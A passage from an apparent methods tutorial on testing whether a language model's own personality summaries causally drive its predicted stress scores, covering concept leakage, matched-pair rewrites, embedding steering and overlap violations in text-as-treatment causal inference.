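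Another test uses existing summaries. A second model, given only the masked summary, converts it into a fixed list of traits and levels, such as "worry: often" and "sociability: low". The researcher turns the list into plain sentences and measures the gap again. If the gap remains, the stated traits can account for it. If it disappears, the predicting model was responding to the tone or to details that the list left out.

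### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Stated traits can themselves carry hidden information, as researchers have found with concept bottleneck models. These models first score an input on a set of named concepts, then make a prediction from those scores. The scores are supposed to mean only what their names suggest. But if training also rewards accurate predictions, a score can absorb other useful information. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this with a formula from earlier work on images:

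leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the correct label. I is mutual information, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If the true value removes 20% of the uncertainty and the model's score removes 35%, the leakage is the extra 15%, which must have come from something other than the concept.

For personality summaries, c could be how much a person worries, as judged by raters from the twenty answers, and ĉ the level the summary states, from "rarely" to "constantly". The label y should be the number the model predicts from the answers alone, not its usual prediction. If the model uses its summary, the summary's errors also affect its usual prediction, so the stated level would be more informative about that prediction than the true level is, even without leakage.

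Suppose a person worries only sometimes but has many other signs of stress, and the model writes "constantly worries". The phrase is then leaky, meaning that it also carries information about the other signs. Changing it to the accurate "sometimes worries" would lower the predicted score and probably make it less accurate. Moreau and colleagues describe the same effect in concept bottleneck models, where correcting a leaky concept can worsen the prediction. Editing a leaky phrase can therefore change the prediction a lot, even though worry in the ordinary sense is only part of the reason.

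One known cause of leakage is an incomplete set of concepts. A three-sentence summary has to leave things out, so information about sleep or money may end up in the words about worry. Information can also leak between concepts, as when a gloomy impression affects how the summary describes a person's diligence and sociability. Training the final step on the true concept values reduces leakage but usually lowers accuracy. The equivalent for a language model is to give it the raters' levels in fixed wording instead of its own summary.

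### Testing one component with matched pairs

If the "calm to anxious" component still predicts the score after the researcher has removed the numbers and grades, the next step is to change the component and see whether the score changes. Measures of association can be a poor substitute for this test. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a language model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. In cases where the similarity was above the median, removing the shared features had an above-median causal effect only 54% of the time.

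For a component of the text, the experiment has four steps:

1. Fix the encoder and the component's direction before collecting any new predictions.
2. Write a calmer and a more anxious version of each summary, with equal length and no numbers or grades.
3. Embed both versions and compute their scores on every component. Keep the pair only if the target component moves by at least one standard deviation and no other moves by more than, say, 0.2.
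4. Put each version under the same twenty answers, have the model predict the number many times, and average the results.

The third step must come before the fourth, so that the predictions can't influence which pairs survive. If m⁺ and m⁻ are the more and less anxious versions, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their scores in standard deviations, then

effect per standard deviation = [Y(x, m⁺) − Y(x, m⁻)] / (s⁺ − s⁻)

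If the scores differ by 2 standard deviations and the average predictions are 24 and 19, the effect is 2.5 points per standard deviation. For comparison, pairs that differ in length but not in anxiety show how far an unrelated change of similar size moves the number.

Sometimes few pairs pass the third step, because more anxious wording also makes a summary less flattering. The researcher can then keep all the pairs and regress the change in the prediction on the changes in all the components:

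ΔY = β₁Δs₁ + β₂Δs₂ + … + βₖΔsₖ + error

This can separate the components only if different pairs change them in different proportions. Some pairs should therefore make the person more anxious but still likeable, and others less likeable but just as calm.

Two versions of a description can match on every other component and still differ in something that could affect the language model's prediction. For example, they may contain different numbers, which encoders represent weakly in sentences. They may also differ in the part of the embedding that the researcher dropped when choosing components. A second encoder helps catch these differences, and so do raters who compare the versions without knowing which trait the researcher meant to change.

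### Why moving the embedding is not enough

Adding two standard deviations of "anxious" to a summary's embedding cannot replace rewriting the summary, because the language model receives the summary's words and never the external encoder's embedding. If the probe's coefficient for that component is b, the probe's prediction changes by 2b, even if the language model does not use its summaries at all. The calculation only restates the correlation. Steering is different because it changes activations that the model itself uses.

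The moved vector has to be turned back into text before it can affect the model. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, point out that an arbitrary vector may not correspond to any coherent text. In their main example, they study which features of the wording in university course descriptions raise enrolment. To revise a description, they move its representation toward the useful feature and decode the result into words. A summary produced this way could form half of a matched pair, but the researcher would have to embed it again to see what else had changed.

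This method is also useful when the researcher has no particular property in mind. It searches for the feature with the largest effect on the outcome, provided that texts with and without the feature both remain common. It estimates the effect by giving more weight to existing texts that display the feature, which avoids creating vectors that no text could have. Repeated summaries of the same person suit this search because chance alone determines which summary the model writes. The largest of many estimated effects is likely to be an overestimate, so the researcher should then test the feature with matched pairs on new people.

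### Treating a text property as a cause

Collecting new responses from human readers is expensive, so researchers who study how a text affects readers often try to isolate one property of it statistically. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) estimate how much a military background in a politician's biography affects voters' 0-to-100 ratings. Biographies that mention military service also tend to differ in length, education and family details.

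The method has an open language model generate each biography, or repeat an existing one word for word, and records the model's internal representation of the text. A neural network compresses this representation into a smaller set of features that help predict the ratings beyond what military background predicts. The analysis then compares the ratings of biographies with and without a military background, adjusting for those features.

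Across 5,291 ratings, the new method gave an estimate that military background raised the score by 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods, which used embeddings from the text encoder BERT, gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points. Nobody knows the true effect, but 45.7 points is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. The new method also had smaller errors in simulations where the true effect was known.

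Finding which property moves the number depends on separability, the assumption that someone could change that property while leaving the other influential properties alone. Military service and education, for example, are separable. When Imai and Nakamura simulated two topics that shared most of their keywords, every method did badly, including theirs. In a personality summary, "anxious" is probably separable from "unsociable" but not from "tense", so asking how anxious wording affects the number when tense wording is held fixed may have no useful answer.

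Imai and Nakamura suggest checking separability by having a person or a model rewrite the text so that only the property of interest changes, then collecting new ratings, though they note that needing new ratings limits this check. When a language model does the rating, each new rating requires only another run, so rewriting can be the main experiment, with statistical adjustment as the check.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, treat the components of a prompt's embedding as causes. They tested each of 201 prompts on the same 185 maths problems, so no prompt could score higher because it had easier problems. They then estimated how the components affected whether a model answered correctly, allowing the effect to vary with the problem. But the prompts differed in many ways, so an effect attributed to a component may come from another property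 that varies with it.

To find out what the components meant, they had GPT-4o score the prompts from another task on seven named patterns, such as how strict the constraints were. They report that the first component "correlates strongly" with constraints, but the correlation was only 0.179, or about 3% of the variance. Its correlation with the prompt's content was 0.140, and no component matched a single pattern. If the same is true of summaries, rewriting them to be more anxious might barely move the component that the researcher named "calm to anxious". In that case, it would be better to test anxious wording directly than to use the component.

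### The overlap problem

Adjusting for the whole embedding might seem the safest way to hold everything else in a summary constant. The trouble is that the embedding also contains the property under study. Let T be 1 if a summary describes the person as a worrier and 0 if it doesn't, and let E be the summary's embedding. Estimating the effect of T with E held fixed requires summaries that have the same E but different values of T. If E determines T, no such summaries exist, and

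P(T = 1 | E) is always 0 or 1

Statisticians call this a violation of overlap, or positivity. A milder violation makes the estimate imprecise. In a linear regression, the standard error of T's coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the controls predict T. An R² of 0.75 doubles the standard error, and an R² of 0.99 multiplies it by ten. A cruder encoder leaves more of the variation in T unexplained but may miss other properties that affect the score.

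For this reason, Imai and Nakamura adjust only for the compressed features, not the full internal representation, and check that these features don't predict the treatment too well. With the BERT-based methods, the estimated probability of a military background was below 1% or above 99% for all 5,291 ratings, so those methods had almost no comparable biographies.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, try to remove the property from the embedding before using the rest as controls. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that are easier to interpret. They choose one feature and strengthen it by varying amounts while the model writes. They then measure how strongly the feature appears in each text and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They embed the texts with a separate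 encoder and subtract from each dimension of the embedding the part that can be predicted from whether a text is in the high or low group. A simpler version drops the first principal component, which in their data held most of the information about the treatment.

In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for the cleaned embeddings produced much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embeddings, which predicted the treatment almost perfectly. But Feldman and colleagues built the artificial outcomes from the same cleaned embeddings they used as controls, so the simulations left out the most worrying case, in which steering changes another property that also affects the outcome.

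Suppose that steering a summary toward anxiety adds 3 points to the stress score but also makes the summary one unit gloomier, which adds another 2. Steered summaries then score 5 points higher on average than unsteered ones. Subtracting each group's average gloom from its gloom scores makes the average zero in both groups, so adjusting linearly for the remaining differences in gloom still gives an estimate of 5, even though the effect of anxiety is 3.

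The paper's theory limits the bias to 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other properties still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly those properties affect the outcome. The bias is therefore small if steering changes little besides its target. A researcher who uses the method for stress scores should check this by measuring gloom, length and flattery separately. The researcher should then put the steered summary into a fresh run without steering, as with steered reasoning.

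Matched pairs avoid the overlap problem because each summary appears once in a calmer version and once in a more anxious one, so the chance of either is one half whatever else the summary contains. Any remaining bias comes from unintended differences between the two versions, which raters can look for by reading them side by side.
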